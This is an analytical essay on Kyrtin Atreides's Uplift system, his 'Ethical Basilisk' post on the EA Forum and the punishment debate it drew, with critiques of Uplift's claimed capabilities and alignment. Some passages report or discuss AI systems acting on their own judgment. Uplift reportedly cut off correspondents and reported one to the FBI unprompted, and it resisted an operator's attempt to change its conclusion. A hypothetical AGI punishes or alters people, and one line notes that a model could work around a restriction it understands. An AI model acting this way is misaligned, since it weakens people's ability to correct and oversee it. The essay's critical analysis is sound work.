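# Kyrtin Atreides's posts on Uplift and AI ethics, and how forum readers received them

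## What Uplift was said to be, and how the forums work

Kyrtin Atreides is the chief operations officer of AGI Laboratory, a group of researchers and engineers that has worked since 2016 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. From 2019 to 2022, he and the group's lead developer, David J. Kelley, ran Uplift, a system that combined software with human contributors. Its makers called it a "mediated artificial superintelligence", or mASI. Atreides also posted his ideas on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site that shares readers with LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. EA Forum readers voted on and argued with his "Ethical Basilisk", a thought experiment about an ethical AGI that rewards and punishes people for their past actions.

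According to a short biography on the website #IAmTranshuman, Atreides came to the field through severe migraines, which he treated by experimenting on himself, and through the futurists and transhumanists he then met in Seattle. The biography also describes a lifelong interest in ethics and in cognitive bias (the systematic errors that people make when they judge quickly), and connects that interest with effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It credits him with equations meant to teach an AGI a computable form of ethics, and with leading the Cognitive Bias Foundation, an open-source project to flag every kind of cognitive bias automatically. His case for Uplift and his case for AGI in government both rest on claims about cognitive bias.

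### One decision, from question to report

Uplift ran on the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a design Kelley had been describing in print since the mid-2010s. In ICOM, a control layer on top of a more conventional reasoning system uses a psychological model of the basic emotions to assign a value to each idea or possible action. These values are supposed to give the system its own motives, so that it pursues some thoughts and drops others without outside instruction.

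Kelley takes the emotional language literally. In Cyber Magazine's *Norn AI system tested by Government of Aruba*, he described an early study in which his team subjected a very simple version of the system to painful stimuli. He said the system "became unhappy and in pain", and that a psychologist told him a human would be expected to respond the same way. He concluded that repeating the study on anything more than a toy system would be close to torture. A reader who doubts that ICOM's values are feelings can still follow the design, because the software uses the values in the same way whether or not they are feelings.

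The last task Uplift completed was what AGI Laboratory describes as a 13-page policy report for a small country, covering more than half a dozen subjects and citing sources. The country was almost certainly Aruba. Cyber Magazine reported on an Aruba study by a system it calls Norn, the name Uplift's makers gave its successor. But Atreides says in that article that colleagues had watched the system for the previous two and a half years, and only Uplift had run that long.

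The team asked the system what steps it would take if it were governing Aruba and wanted to diversify the economy and set up a trade hub. The magazine's headline describes the Government of Aruba as testing the system, but in the article the team sets the question and the government has no part. The system already had a store of knowledge when it received the question. As Atreides explained in The Entropy Podcast's *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, each system starts from a "seed", a body of mostly written material, and builds on it. It stores its knowledge as a graph, a web of items and the links between them. The choice of seed matters a good deal. Uplift's seed included a large amount of one co-founder's writing, and the team found by accident that the system had picked up many of his quirks of thought.

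Mediators, the people whose contributions feed into an mASI's decisions, could then use a separate tool to inspect the items the system was working on, which its makers call thoughts. They could attach metadata (added information about the item) and emotional ratings to these items, and ICOM took these contributions into its own valuation. An anecdote from Atreides suggests that the contributions counted as evidence rather than orders. He told The Entropy Podcast that he once used his privileged access to feed in manipulated contributions, hoping to reverse one of the system's conclusions. The conclusion didn't change, and a stray thought appeared that read "I see what you did there." This was a single trial that Atreides ran himself and recounted from memory, and it would take the logs to show how often such attempts succeeded.

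The thoughts went through an internal cycle that ended in text. For Aruba, that text was a report that arrived in Atreides's email before, he says, any human had seen its contents. It proposed shipping and logistics, financial services, medical tourism, education and high technology as areas for growth. It also recommended a real-time model of the region's shipping, air traffic and finance, prices below those of competing ports, and a legal framework that would make the island a "Swiss bank of the Caribbean". According to Cyber Magazine, the makers designed the system to recommend policies and take no direct action.

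Atreides calls the 2019–2022 system the seventh generation of ICOM and says the team built it to run "in slow motion", which suited research but ruled out commercial use. It could add to its knowledge over time but could not use more computing power when a problem required it. Norn, the eighth generation, is supposed to remove that limit, run in real time and improve its own code.

The description gives little detail about how much the human mediators contributed, which is what a skeptic would most want to know. Cyber Magazine reports that the team left the system to work "unaided" on the Aruba question, yet in the same article Kelley says that such systems integrate contributions directly from humans. These statements could both be true if the mediators had contributed earlier, or if "unaided" means only that nobody edited the text. But they lead to very different views of who wrote the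 report. Settling that would require knowing how many mediators took part, how the software weighed one person's rating against another's, and which sentences began as a mediator's words. AGI Laboratory refers readers to a contact form on the Norn website for technical material on Uplift's milestones. For other information, it points to its peer-reviewed papers and the project's old site, Uplift.bio, which it has kept online.

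The same difficulty applies to the best-known behavior from Uplift's early months. The project reported that on 15 June 2019 the system produced an outreach message in which it called itself "I". No outside observer has confirmed this. Even if the report is accurate, it is weak evidence of a self, because a system seeded with human writing and fed by people who write in the first person is likely to produce the pronoun. A record of where the sentence came from, and whether a mediator had edited it, would be more informative.

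### Why Atreides thinks societies need such a system

*The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023), published in a Polish journal of philosophy and science, gives the fullest version of the argument behind the project. Atreides starts from specialization. As knowledge deepens, each expert can cover less of it. Much is lost when experts talk to one another, and gaps open between their fields faster than new specialists can fill them. Meanwhile, governments keep adding rules. The 2022 US tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000. Nobody holds that much in mind, so people simplify, which in his account means falling back on cognitive biases, of which he counts about 200.

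He thinks the usual remedies make matters worse. A new procedure against bias adds complexity, which is what drove people to rely on bias, and it may improve the one measure officials watch while the bias moves somewhere less visible. Hiring consultants passes the problem to other humans with the same limits. He says tool AI, meaning systems that perform tasks without understanding them, cannot help either, and that the tool AI behind news feeds and search engines is already doing enormous harm by making users more predictable and more polarized. He compares these systems to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal.

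Atreides's page counts do show that no legislator can read everything, but his Colorado River example supports his argument less well. Under a 1922 compact, the states of the American Southwest allotted themselves 15 million acre-feet of water a year, more than the river carries on average. Atreides offers this as a case of complexity exceeding what human minds can handle, but simple subtraction is enough to find the shortfall. If the states have kept promising water that does not exist, the more likely reason is that none of them wanted to be the one to give some up, and a better analyst would not change that.

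The remedy he proposes has two parts. The first is collective intelligence, a group's ability to judge better than its members do. He says groups can "generate superintelligence" if they work together through structures that reduce cognitive bias. He uses the word in a much weaker sense than most writers on AI risk, who mean a mind that far outstrips every human in nearly every field. This helps explain why a slow research system with human helpers has "superintelligence" in its name.

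For support he goes back to the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair and found the middle guess within one percent of the truth. The arithmetic behind such results is simple and exact. Take the average of a group's guesses. Its squared error equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their guesses:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

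Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is each person's guess and c is the average guess. Suppose the true value is 100. If two people guess 90 and 110, their average is exactly 100, although each is off by 10. If they guess 110 and 114, their average is 112, and its squared error of 144 is barely below 148, the average of their individual squared errors. So Atreides is right that diversity helps, and the formula shows by how much. It also shows that averaging removes only the errors on which people differ, so a bias shared by the whole group remains. Galton's fairgoers wrote their guesses down separately, whereas people who work together can lead one another into the same mistake. Whether collective intelligence reduced bias in Uplift therefore depends on how varied its mediators were and how independently they worked. Policy advice also often can't be checked against a measured answer afterwards,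 as guesses of the ox's weight could.

The second part is AGI itself, which he thinks could expand its capacity to fit the problem, as no human can. He would have it advise governments but not govern, and would introduce it a few countries at a time. He wants many such systems, each seeded with a different culture or philosophy and answerable to the others, so that the group could overpower any one that went bad. He made the same proposal to The Entropy Podcast as his answer to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and not merely understand it. This is the mediator idea with AI systems in place of people, and it is vulnerable to shared errors in the same way, because systems with different seeds but the same architecture may still fail together.

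In writing, Atreides reserves the term AGI for systems that match the average human over a wide variety of tasks and that also have emotional experience, consciousness and free will to the extent that humans do. In the podcast, he sorted the many definitions of AGI into low, middle and high, and said that Uplift had met many of the middle ones. He called consciousness "the C word" and said he prefers to stay out of the subject. Readers could therefore take the claim that his laboratory had built an AGI in several ways, and his written definition is the most ambitious of them.

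### Karma, screening and three separate sites

LessWrong and the EA Forum run on the same open-source software, so their voting works in much the same way. Readers vote a post or comment up or down, and the sum of those votes is its karma. Votes from members who have earned a lot of karma count for more. Anyone can also cast a "strong" vote, which for a long-standing member may count for several ordinary ones. A user's own karma is roughly the sum of other people's votes on everything the user has written. Posts with high karma stay on the front page longer than posts with low karma.

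Karma is therefore a poor measure of how many people disliked something, and a worse measure of whether it was true. A score of minus five can come from five newcomers who mildly disliked a post or from one veteran who strongly disliked it. Readers vote a post down because they think it is wrong, unclear, badly argued or out of place, and only the written replies give reasons. Both sites now also have a separate agreement vote on comments, so a reader can mark a comment as worth reading but mistaken.

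LessWrong also screens newcomers. A moderator must approve a new user's first post or comment before it appears, and the site lists rejected posts on a public page. The workload grew heavy once chatbots became common. In July 2025 one moderator estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day wrote in to say they had discovered an emergent, self-aware process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table suggested a lower average of about eight a day in the previous month, up from less than one a day in earlier periods. The moderators were then handling about 30 new users each morning and rejecting more than half, probably more than three quarters, for submitting machine-written text. By early 2026 stories of awakened chatbots had become less frequent. More plausible accounts of machine-learning experiments done with a chatbot's help replaced them, and the moderators disagreed about whether a few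 of these were genuine.

A first post today about a software system that refers to itself as "I" would be one of many similar submissions. But Uplift had shut down in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the moderators' figures don't show how anyone would have received such a post at the time. No post by Atreides on LessWrong has been found, and he may never have submitted one.

The Alignment Forum is narrower, focusing on technical discussion of the alignment problem. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong. Other LessWrong users' writing appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or moderator promotes it. No post by Atreides has turned up there either.

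Atreides's thread is on the EA Forum, which belongs to the effective altruism movement and covers global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. The forum has its own accounts and moderators, and karma earned on LessWrong does not carry over. Many people read both sites, and an objection raised on one would often be familiar to readers of the other. Still, the votes and replies Atreides received came from EA Forum readers and don't represent the judgment of LessWrong.

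## The posts, the votes and the argument about punishment

Searches of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for the username "Kyrtin", Atreides's full name, "mASI" and "Uplift" turned up nothing by him. He may still have written there under another name, or written posts that he later deleted or that moderators rejected.

Atreides has one post and three comments on the EA Forum, where he writes as Kyrtin. The post introduces the Ethical Basilisk and links to a paper that sets it out. In all three comments, he replies to objections made beneath the post.

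The objector was almost certainly Arturo Macias, another member of the forum. The first objection ends with a link to *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* (Macias, 2023), an essay from April 2023, and a promise to credit Atreides there for making the same argument earlier. Macias added a comment crediting Atreides under the essay on 24 August 2023, so Atreides's post was up by then and had probably been posted recently. The two later objections continue the first one's argument in the same style and are very likely also by Macias.

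### A score of 1

In February 2026 the post had a score of 1 and six comments, half of them by Atreides. In April 2026 his profile showed 0 karma. The forum's software counts an author's own vote in a new post's score but not in the author's karma, so one would expect these numbers if no one else had voted. They could also result from a few upvotes canceled by downvotes of equal weight. Neither number distinguishes readers who rejected the paper from the much larger group who never saw it.

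Macias's own essay reached a political conclusion close to Atreides's. Macias argued that nuclear weapons already put humanity in acute danger, that human institutions are too unreliable to manage that danger, and that an AGI could govern better because it would predict better and have no private interests. The essay scored 11 and drew eleven comments, including his own. Jackson Wagner, who wrote the highest-scoring reply, disagreed at length. He thought AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war and wanted a pause of a few years for alignment research.

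So at least some readers were willing to discuss handing government to an AGI. Part of the difference may be that Macias put his whole argument on the forum page, while Atreides sent readers to another site for his, but two posts are too few to tell.

Atreides had presented the post as a test of whether effective altruists would do better at ethics than the average person, or whether emotion drove them more than ethics did. He wrote that one of the movement's wealthiest members, whom he did not name, had already failed by investing repeatedly in "AI frauds", and that he would learn from the response to his post whether this failure was random or systemic. He also wrote that nobody had refuted any point in the paper, though several people had found parts of it emotionally unappealing.

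A thread with one objector isn't enough to answer the question Atreides posed. Most of the people who didn't respond had probably not read the paper, so their silence isn't evidence about their ethics. The one person who did respond argued from game theory and the economics of punishment, and did not complain about the paper's emotional appeal.

### What the thought experiment claims

Macias's first comment mentions Eleazar, a figure in the paper whom the ethical AGI would punish for his past. The reasoning behind the punishment emerges in the discussion under the post.

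Atreides measures the ethical value of an act by multiplying how much it changes people's quality of life by the number of people affected and the time the effect lasts. An act that improves a thousand lives by one unit for ten years is worth 10,000 units, and an act that worsens them by the same amount is worth minus 10,000. He holds that harm counts exactly as much as benefit and that the passage of time alone changes neither. In his account, a person's acts, but not their beliefs or intentions, add up to a balance, which reward or punishment gradually moves back toward a neutral point.

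He then adds that any real AGI would apply ethics as far as it could. From these premises he predicts that a few thousand rich investors will be "paying for their crimes" for billions of years, if people ever learn to extend life without limit. He gives no calculation in the thread, but multiplying the number of people harmed by the years each lost can easily produce such a figure. If one decision took three years of decent life from each of a billion people, the loss would be three billion person-years, and one person making up for it year for year would need three billion years.

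Nobody in the thread specifies the crimes. Given the remark about AI frauds, Atreides seems to mean that these investors funded the wrong AI companies and so held back the right kind of AI. If so, justifying the punishment would require showing that a better project existed, that it lacked only money, and that the money would have brought the benefits forward by a definite number of years. Any error in that number would produce a proportional error in the result of the multiplication. Atreides also had a stake in the verdict, as an officer of a laboratory that said it had built the right kind of system.

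The name alludes to an older thought experiment. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a user called Roko argued on that site in 2010 that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not worked to create it. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk.

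Atreides says his version differs from Roko's in that it makes no difference whether anyone reads it. This follows from his premises, because if beliefs never count, ignorance excuses nobody and knowledge adds no guilt. The difference also affects the objections. Most commenters rejected Roko's argument, and one of their reasons, according to LessWrong, was that such an AI would have no real reason to follow through. Roko's AI punishes to influence what people do before it exists, and by the time it could punish anyone, that influence has either worked or failed. The AGI that Atreides describes punishes people for what they did, whether or not it influenced them.

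### Whether a powerful AI would bother to punish

Macias began with a premise he quoted from the paper, that an ethical system "with any practical value" must be able to reward people who do good. He compared ethical systems to linear algebra. Knowing linear algebra may win somebody a professorship, but its theorems would be just as true if nobody gained anything from knowing them. This is a fair point about ethical theories, but the premise is about practical value and reads more naturally as a claim about institutions, which need some way to act on their judgments.

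His other objection was harder to answer. He wrote that the past cannot be changed and an almighty AGI has no need of deterrence, so it would probably spare Eleazar. He called this elementary game theory. In game theory, a threat is credible only if whoever makes it will still want to carry it out when the time comes. By the time the AGI exists, the investors will already have invested. Punishing them would add suffering without undoing any of the harm, so a benevolent AGI would have no motive to do it.

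Atreides replied that ethics is not game-theoretic. He defined it as the point at which all bias has been removed from moral systems, and said that no ethical system in this sense has ever existed. (In the same comment, he said that a working AGI had already run from 2019 to 2022.) He also appealed to common opinion, writing that moral systems around the world agree on principles of reward and punishment, and that virtually every idea of an afterlife leaves these to some more capable being.

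Macias attributed the agreement to every society's need to deter future offences, for which societies accept the loss of welfare that punishment causes today. If he is right, the agreement gives little support to the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whatever the consequences. Even if he is wrong, Atreides is badly placed to rely on common opinion, because comparing cultures would not remove a bias they all share, just as averaging the guesses of Galton's fairgoers would not have removed an error they all made.

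To show why a more capable authority punishes less, Macias gave a formula:

expected punishment = probability of conviction × intensity of punishment

Suppose an expected punishment of 10 units is enough to deter people from an offence. If the police catch one offender in ten, the sentence has to be 100. If they catch half, it can fall to 20, and if they catch everyone, 10 is enough. Better detection therefore lets a society deter crime equally well with milder sentences. Macias called this the whole history of progress in penal justice, which is too strong. Eighteenth-century England fits his claim, since it had no professional police force and prescribed death for some two hundred offences, many of them thefts. But American prison sentences grew longer in the last decades of the twentieth century, while forensic science was improving.

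The formula also doesn't establish his conclusion. A probability can't exceed 1, so the sentence can't fall below 10. An AGI that saw everything would still punish each offender, though mildly. Total punishment would fall only if there were fewer offences. With ten offenders, the total is 100 whether one serves 100 or all ten serve 10.

Macias needs a further premise to get from mild punishment to none, namely that the AGI has something better than deterrence. He supplied it in his last comment, where he wrote that punishment is a crude mechanism for dealings among near peers and that a powerful enough AGI "can control or even alter" human beings. This fills the gap in the argument but makes the AGI look much less benevolent, since plenty of people would rather serve a sentence than have a machine rewrite their character. The argument would also work with a milder premise, that the AGI might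 protect potential victims so thoroughly that offences no longer succeeded. Without some premise of this kind, the fact that the past can't be changed is no argument against punishment, because every court punishes past acts. Macias conceded that punishing people now could change how others behave later.

Atreides did not dispute the calculation. Writing as Kyrtin, he answered that the purpose of ethics is to measure the value of what people do and to react in proportion, and that changing behaviour is at most a by-product. A system that can measure value and chooses not to react appropriately is not ethical, he wrote. He also dismissed the emphasis on power because, he said, collective intelligence always beats a standalone system. Even if that were true, a group of AI systems strong enough to control events would have as little need for deterrence as a single one.

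### Two ways of keeping the account

Macias stated his main assumption openly: "Ethics is about welfare maximization." If so, punishment is justified only if it makes someone's life better, and punishment that deters nobody is a waste. Retributivists disagree. They believe people should be punished because they deserve it, whatever the effect on later behaviour. Kant gave the best-known illustration. He wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. He thought justice required this even though there would be no society left to protect.

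Game theory can't show which of these views is right, because it takes an agent's values as given. Macias's argument works against an AGI that cares only about welfare, since it would gain nothing by punishing Eleazar. Atreides was describing an AGI that cares about giving people what they deserve, which would gain something by punishing him, so its threat is credible. Both men call their AGI ethical, and for much of the thread they were arguing about what "ethical" means.

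Suppose an investor causes 100 units of harm, and the AGI then inflicts 100 units of suffering on him, which gives his victims nothing. Atreides keeps an account for each person, so by his method the investor's balance returns to zero. Macias adds up everybody's welfare, and by that method the punishment raises the total loss from 100 units to 200.

This is awkward for Atreides because he bases his own measure on quality of life. By that measure, the punishment lowers someone's quality of life, so the AGI now has a balance of minus 100. A human judge could answer that she meant to do justice, but Atreides has ruled out intentions. His conclusion needs a rule that suffering counts differently when the sufferer deserves it. Many retributivists hold something like that, but he doesn't state such a rule in the thread.

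The AGI could also settle the account with less harm by requiring the investor to do 100 units of good for the people he harmed, which would bring both his balance and the world's total back to zero. "Paying for their crimes" might mean this, but Atreides speaks of punishment throughout and calls it negative value, which suggests suffering. Measuring a harm exactly does not show that suffering is the appropriate reaction to it, and Macias was challenging that inference.

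Atreides's main argument for the step is about symmetry. Any system that treated positive and negative value unequally, he wrote, would be "discriminatory, unstable, and unethical". Macias asked why it would be unstable, granting that it might be among several beings of similar power. Atreides replied that a system which reacts only to some fraction of people's acts, "according to bias", is unstable and unethical. That objection applies to a judge who lets friends off, but not to a rule that rewards all good acts and punishes nobody, which is lenient but favours no one. The obvious reason to expect trouble from such a rule is that people would commit more offences if they went unpunished, but this is an argument from deterrence, which Atreides had just said was not the point.

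Atreides also wrote that humanity would face extinction, and deserve it, in any scenario where the investors went unpunished. He doesn't explain how leaving them unpunished would lead to extinction. His claim that humanity would deserve it conflicts with his opening post, where he holds people accountable in proportion to their responsibilities, because most people have no say in how a few thousand investors spend their money or whether anyone punishes those investors for it.

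### Punishment without intention

Retributivism is a respectable answer to Macias, but few retributivists would accept Atreides's version of it. They usually hold that what people deserve depends on what they intended, or at least on what they knew or should have known. Suppose two nurses each give a patient a fatal injection, one because she wants the patient dead and the other because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. On Atreides's measure they deserve the same, because the harm is identical. A would-be poisoner whose dose happens to cure the victim would deserve a reward. Atreides accepts the general consequence, at least for the law. He wrote that if legal systems were based on ethics, they would never treat beliefs or intentions as relevant.

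He reaches this position by listing beliefs and intentions among "cognitive bias factors". But an intention is a fact about a person, not a systematic error of judgment. A court can be mistaken about whether the first nurse meant to kill, and correcting its biases would help it find out, but the answer would still matter. His appeal to common opinion adds to the difficulty, because the moral systems that agree on reward and punishment also agree, very widely, that accidents differ from crimes. Atreides counts the first agreement as evidence and the second as bias, but gives no test for distinguishing them.

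IAmTranshuman describes his equations for AGI as designed to make a system's ethics improve as its cognitive capacities grow, until they reach a quality that unmodified humans can't attain. A defender might therefore say that human intuitions are a poor guide, and that a verdict people find monstrous might only be beyond their understanding. But this argument could be used to defend any verdict equally well, including the opposite one.

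Legal systems sometimes punish people regardless of intention. A shop may pay a fine for selling spoiled food even if the owner didn't know it was spoiled. Such penalties are usually modest, and lawmakers defend them mainly as a way to make businesses careful, which again justifies punishment by its effect on future behaviour. Atreides proposes dropping both the requirement of intention and the deterrent justification for the most severe punishment anyone could impose. In his opening post, he says that some effective altruists had been sitting "unwittingly" in the middle of the case the paper describes. Most retributivists would treat their ignorance as a reason to punish them less, or not at all, unless they ought to have known better.

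## Objections to the claims about capability and alignment

While defending the Ethical Basilisk, Atreides made two larger claims that Macias did not address. He wrote that the system run from 2019 to 2022 had demonstrated "all of the necessary capacities of actual AGI", and that these included the ability to understand and adhere to any moral system, which he considers necessary for solving the hardest version of the alignment problem. Nobody in the thread asked him for evidence of either claim.

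An older criticism of Uplift comes from outside the forums. In *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?*, published in Mind Matters in May 2021, Eric Holloway commented on some of the project's publicity that a reader had sent in. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, publishes Mind Matters. The site openly defends "human exceptionalism", so its writers had a reason to doubt machine minds before they looked at Uplift. Holloway's two main points do not depend on that belief. He found it "very hard to decipher what exactly Uplift is" and suspected that people were doing much of the work.

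### How much of the design is public

On the EA Forum, Macias came closest to making the first complaint by asking whether there was any documentation of Atreides's ethical system. Atreides answered that it was "baked into a few different papers" he had written since 2020, but didn't name any of them. Nobody in the thread asked how Uplift worked.

Anyone can request AGI Laboratory's technical summary through a contact form, but the laboratory decides who receives it. A critic who quotes from it therefore can't count on other readers being able to check the quotation.

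Holloway's complaint was fairer in 2021 than it is now, because *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers* (Atreides, 2023) has since described the design at some length. Uplift attached emotional values to every item in its graph and to the surfaces where items connect. To answer an email, a system of this kind selects items from the graph and passes them to a language model, which makes several attempts to turn them into sentences. The system grades each attempt by how well it preserves the intended meaning, and rewrites the prompt if none is good enough.

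A programmer could build a similar system from the description, but reproducing this one would require the emotional values, the rule for grading sentences, and the formula for changing a value based on a mediator's rating. Of the emotional values, Atreides writes that emotions influence one another through "one or more matrices, at one or more levels and time scales", which would fit many different programs.

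Atreides says Uplift started from less than a gigabyte of material, nearly all of it text, and grew to more than 1.6 terabytes in under 1,000 cycles, on less than $200 of cloud computing a month. He notes that large language models train on tens of terabytes of text, and he credits his architecture with a 10,000-fold advantage in efficiency. But this comparison counts only Uplift's starting material. It omits the training corpus of the language model Uplift relied on to write its sentences, and the knowledge its mediators had spent decades acquiring. The growth of the database doesn't show learning either, since a database that stores emotional values for every item and connection will grow whether or not those values are any good.

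### Who deserves credit for an answer

Holloway called Uplift "Soylent AI", after the 1973 film *Soylent Green*, in which a popular food turns out to be made of people. He argued that a human reviewing the prompts could steer the system to the right part of its knowledge graph and perhaps adjust the reply, so it would be no surprise that the output read better than a fully automatic system's.

The makers were always open about the system's use of human mediators, and they put "mediated" in its name. The disagreement is over how much the software added to what the mediators already knew.

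The best evidence for the software is an exchange that Atreides dates to 12 February 2021. He used the team's "Bypass" function, which put questions to Uplift without the module through which mediators contributed, to ask whether the system would choose human extinction or the killing of millions to prevent it. The reply was two labels from the graph, "[no Kobayashi maru] [save the millions]". The *Kobayashi Maru* is a test for cadets in *Star Trek* that is designed to be unwinnable, and Captain Kirk beats it by changing the terms. Atreides took the reply to mean that Uplift had recognized a trap and chosen a third option. He judged that in six words it had outperformed both GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and every human who accepts the choice as given.

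Mediators weren't involved in this answer, so they couldn't have adjusted it, and Holloway's explanation doesn't fully cover it. But the system had been running for more than a year and a half, and its memory still held whatever mediators had added in that time. Atreides also revealed that the question was a test by telling the system that he called it the "Ozymandias Test". The reply is ambiguous too, since "Save the millions" could simply mean refusing to kill them, which was one of the two options offered and ends in extinction. Uplift proposed no way of saving everyone. GPT-4 also proposed no way out and declined to choose. Atreides, who wrote the question and did the interpreting and scoring himself, counted that as a choice of extinction.

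His broader claim is even harder to test. In November 2023 he wrote that Uplift remained the most advanced AI system "by a very wide margin", measured by the policy report it had finished in January 2022. A report has no score, so the claim could be proved wrong only if he said beforehand what a rival system must produce to match Uplift and who would judge it. No forum commenter raised this objection.

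### Kelley's comparison with human groups

Kelley did run a comparison that could have contradicted his claims. Mind Matters quoted publicity that cites his preliminary work as showing that systems of this type "outperform human intellect across the board". According to that publicity, a group of average people using an mASI beat a team of highly intelligent people who had trained together. The publicity doesn't give the groups' scores, their sizes or the margin between them.

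Including a trained team was a good decision, because comparing a group with individuals would have favored the system. But the test limits what any result could show. Kelley used the University of California Matrix Reasoning Task, which has 23 problems and a ten-minute limit. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from eight options. Pahor, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a Matrix Reasoning Task for Mobile Devices*, gave it to 713 students at two campuses. After they removed ten outliers, the average score was 12.55, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was about 4, and the best score was 22.

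A perfect 23 is therefore about 2.6 standard deviations above the average student. That would be an excellent result for a person, and people come close to it. The test cannot distinguish a superintelligence from a very bright undergraduate, because both could score at or near the maximum. It also measures a narrow skill. Scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test, but only 0.13 with college grades (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). A perfect score therefore cannot establish superintelligence "across the board", or the ability to advise a small country on how to govern itself.

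Groups also do well on such tests without any AI. Suppose that each of five people has a 55% chance of solving a problem, roughly the students' average, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the seven wrong options. If they vote and break ties at random, they will choose the right answer about 82% of the time. Their expected score is about 19 out of 23, compared with less than 13 for each person alone. Real groups will usually gain less, because nearly everyone is drawn to some of the same wrong answers. Still, voting alone could explain a large gap between the scores of an mASI and a single person.

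Time is another difficulty because Uplift was slow and unscalable by design, as Atreides repeated in the EA Forum thread. If the mASI group had longer than ten minutes, its score can't be compared with the scores of the students, who had a time limit.

### A test that could separate them

A fairer experiment would keep the people the same and change only the software. Recruit sixty mediators, say, and divide them into twelve groups of five. Each group takes the test three times with equal time: once by discussion and a vote, once through Uplift, and once through a dummy version with the same screens, in which a plain average of the mediators' ratings stands in for ICOM's emotional values. Different groups do the three rounds in different orders, so that practice doesn't favour one of them. Then:

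credit due to ICOM = score with Uplift − score of the same people with the dummy

Suppose individuals average 12.5 points, voting groups 19, groups with the dummy 19.5, and groups with Uplift 20. Comparing the Uplift groups with individuals would show a gain of 7.5 points, but only the half-point difference between the Uplift and dummy groups would come from the architecture.

The matrix test suits this design because it has three parallel forms, and Pahor and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between them. Some mediators may already know the published problems, or the system's graph may contain them, so the experimenters should write new ones. The rules behind the problems are explicit enough to generate as many as they need. Testing twelve groups is also much better than testing one, because a single sitting gives only a rough measure of ability. When 205 students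 took two forms of the test about two weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was only 0.62.

For policy advice, the same groups could write reports with and without the system, in the same format and length. Judges who didn't know which reports used the system would score them on factual errors, missing costs and steps a government could actually take. A few reports written under the Bypass function would show what the software could do alone.

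The laboratory planned a related study. *E-governance Experimental Framework Using a Mediated Artificial Superintelligence (mASI) System Research Study* (2021) is a four-page plan to compare methods of electronic governance across different groups, with an mASI as the agent. It contains no results.

Uplift's slowness, which Atreides points out, is a fair reason for running few trials. Twelve groups answering 23 problems each comes to 276 answers, and Uplift went through fewer than 1,000 growth cycles in total. It could work on several things in one cycle, though, so the test was probably feasible. Slowness doesn't explain leaving out a control group, and it won't apply to Norn, which the makers say runs in real time.

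### Why an emotional AGI might still be misaligned

Atreides starts his case on alignment by arguing that people can do what they do only because something motivates them. He says human emotion is the only motivational system known to support such abilities, citing the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Daniel Kahneman. He thinks a purely logical substitute would be many orders of magnitude harder to build. He concludes that a real AGI will have human-like emotions, and that the term "AGI" excludes the "powerful optimizer" that many writers on AI risk fear, a system that selects actions by how well they achieve a fixed goal.

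Part of this is a matter of definition. If "AGI" excludes optimizers, a dangerous optimizer is not an AGI, but it is still just as dangerous. The claim about difficulty is a prediction, and it could be true without helping much, because something very hard to build can still get built. Having emotions also does not stop anyone from pursuing one goal at everyone else's expense. Ambition and jealousy are emotions, and they have driven many people to ruin others.

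The claim that Uplift could "understand and adhere to" any moral system combines two abilities that often don't occur together. A tax lawyer may understand the law very well and still cheat on her own return. Alignment concerns what motivates a system to act, and explaining a rule well is weak evidence of being motivated to follow it. An AI model could likewise describe a restriction accurately and still work around it to finish a task.

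Evidence that Uplift would adhere to whatever moral system it was given therefore needs to come from its conduct. Atreides explains that the team's testable basis for alignment was SSIVA theory, a moral philosophy held by Kelley, the lead developer. Because this is only one system, and one its developer already favored, it can't show that Uplift would have adhered to an arbitrary one. A stronger test would give Uplift rules its makers dislike, in a situation where breaking them would help it finish a task and it had no reason to think anyone was watching.

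Atreides says that Uplift stopped corresponding with several trolls and people who seemed mentally unstable, and reported one of them to the FBI. If it did so unprompted, that is a sign of independence, and perhaps of good judgment. He also says that he tried to manipulate one of its conclusions and failed, which can be read in a similar way. But a system that its operator can't talk out of a conclusion is also harder to correct when the conclusion is wrong.

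Atreides proposes, as the complete solution, a group of culturally diverse AGIs in which each system's influence matches its following, so a population split 50/40/10 would have influence in those proportions. This works for dividing a budget, but it gives less guidance on whether to permit euthanasia, where one side may consider a crime the least that the other would accept. The proposal also assumes that somebody has already aligned each member system.

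Two recent works on LessWrong bear on that assumption, although neither is a reply to Atreides. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, starts from a similar premise, that AGI will probably come from a learning algorithm like the brain's. One of his two plans for making it safe is to work out how human social instincts such as compassion and norm-following operate, then build something like them into the AGI's reward function, which determines what the system finds rewarding. He reasons that such a plan could work in principle because at least a few humans turn out wise and kind.

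Beyond that, the two men disagree. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be badly misaligned by default, unless someone invents techniques to prevent it. He sees the brain-like design as the source of the danger, and thinks the right social drives might be a remedy, though nobody yet knows how to supply them. He wrote that both his plans have "severe issues", and that he didn't yet know what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do.

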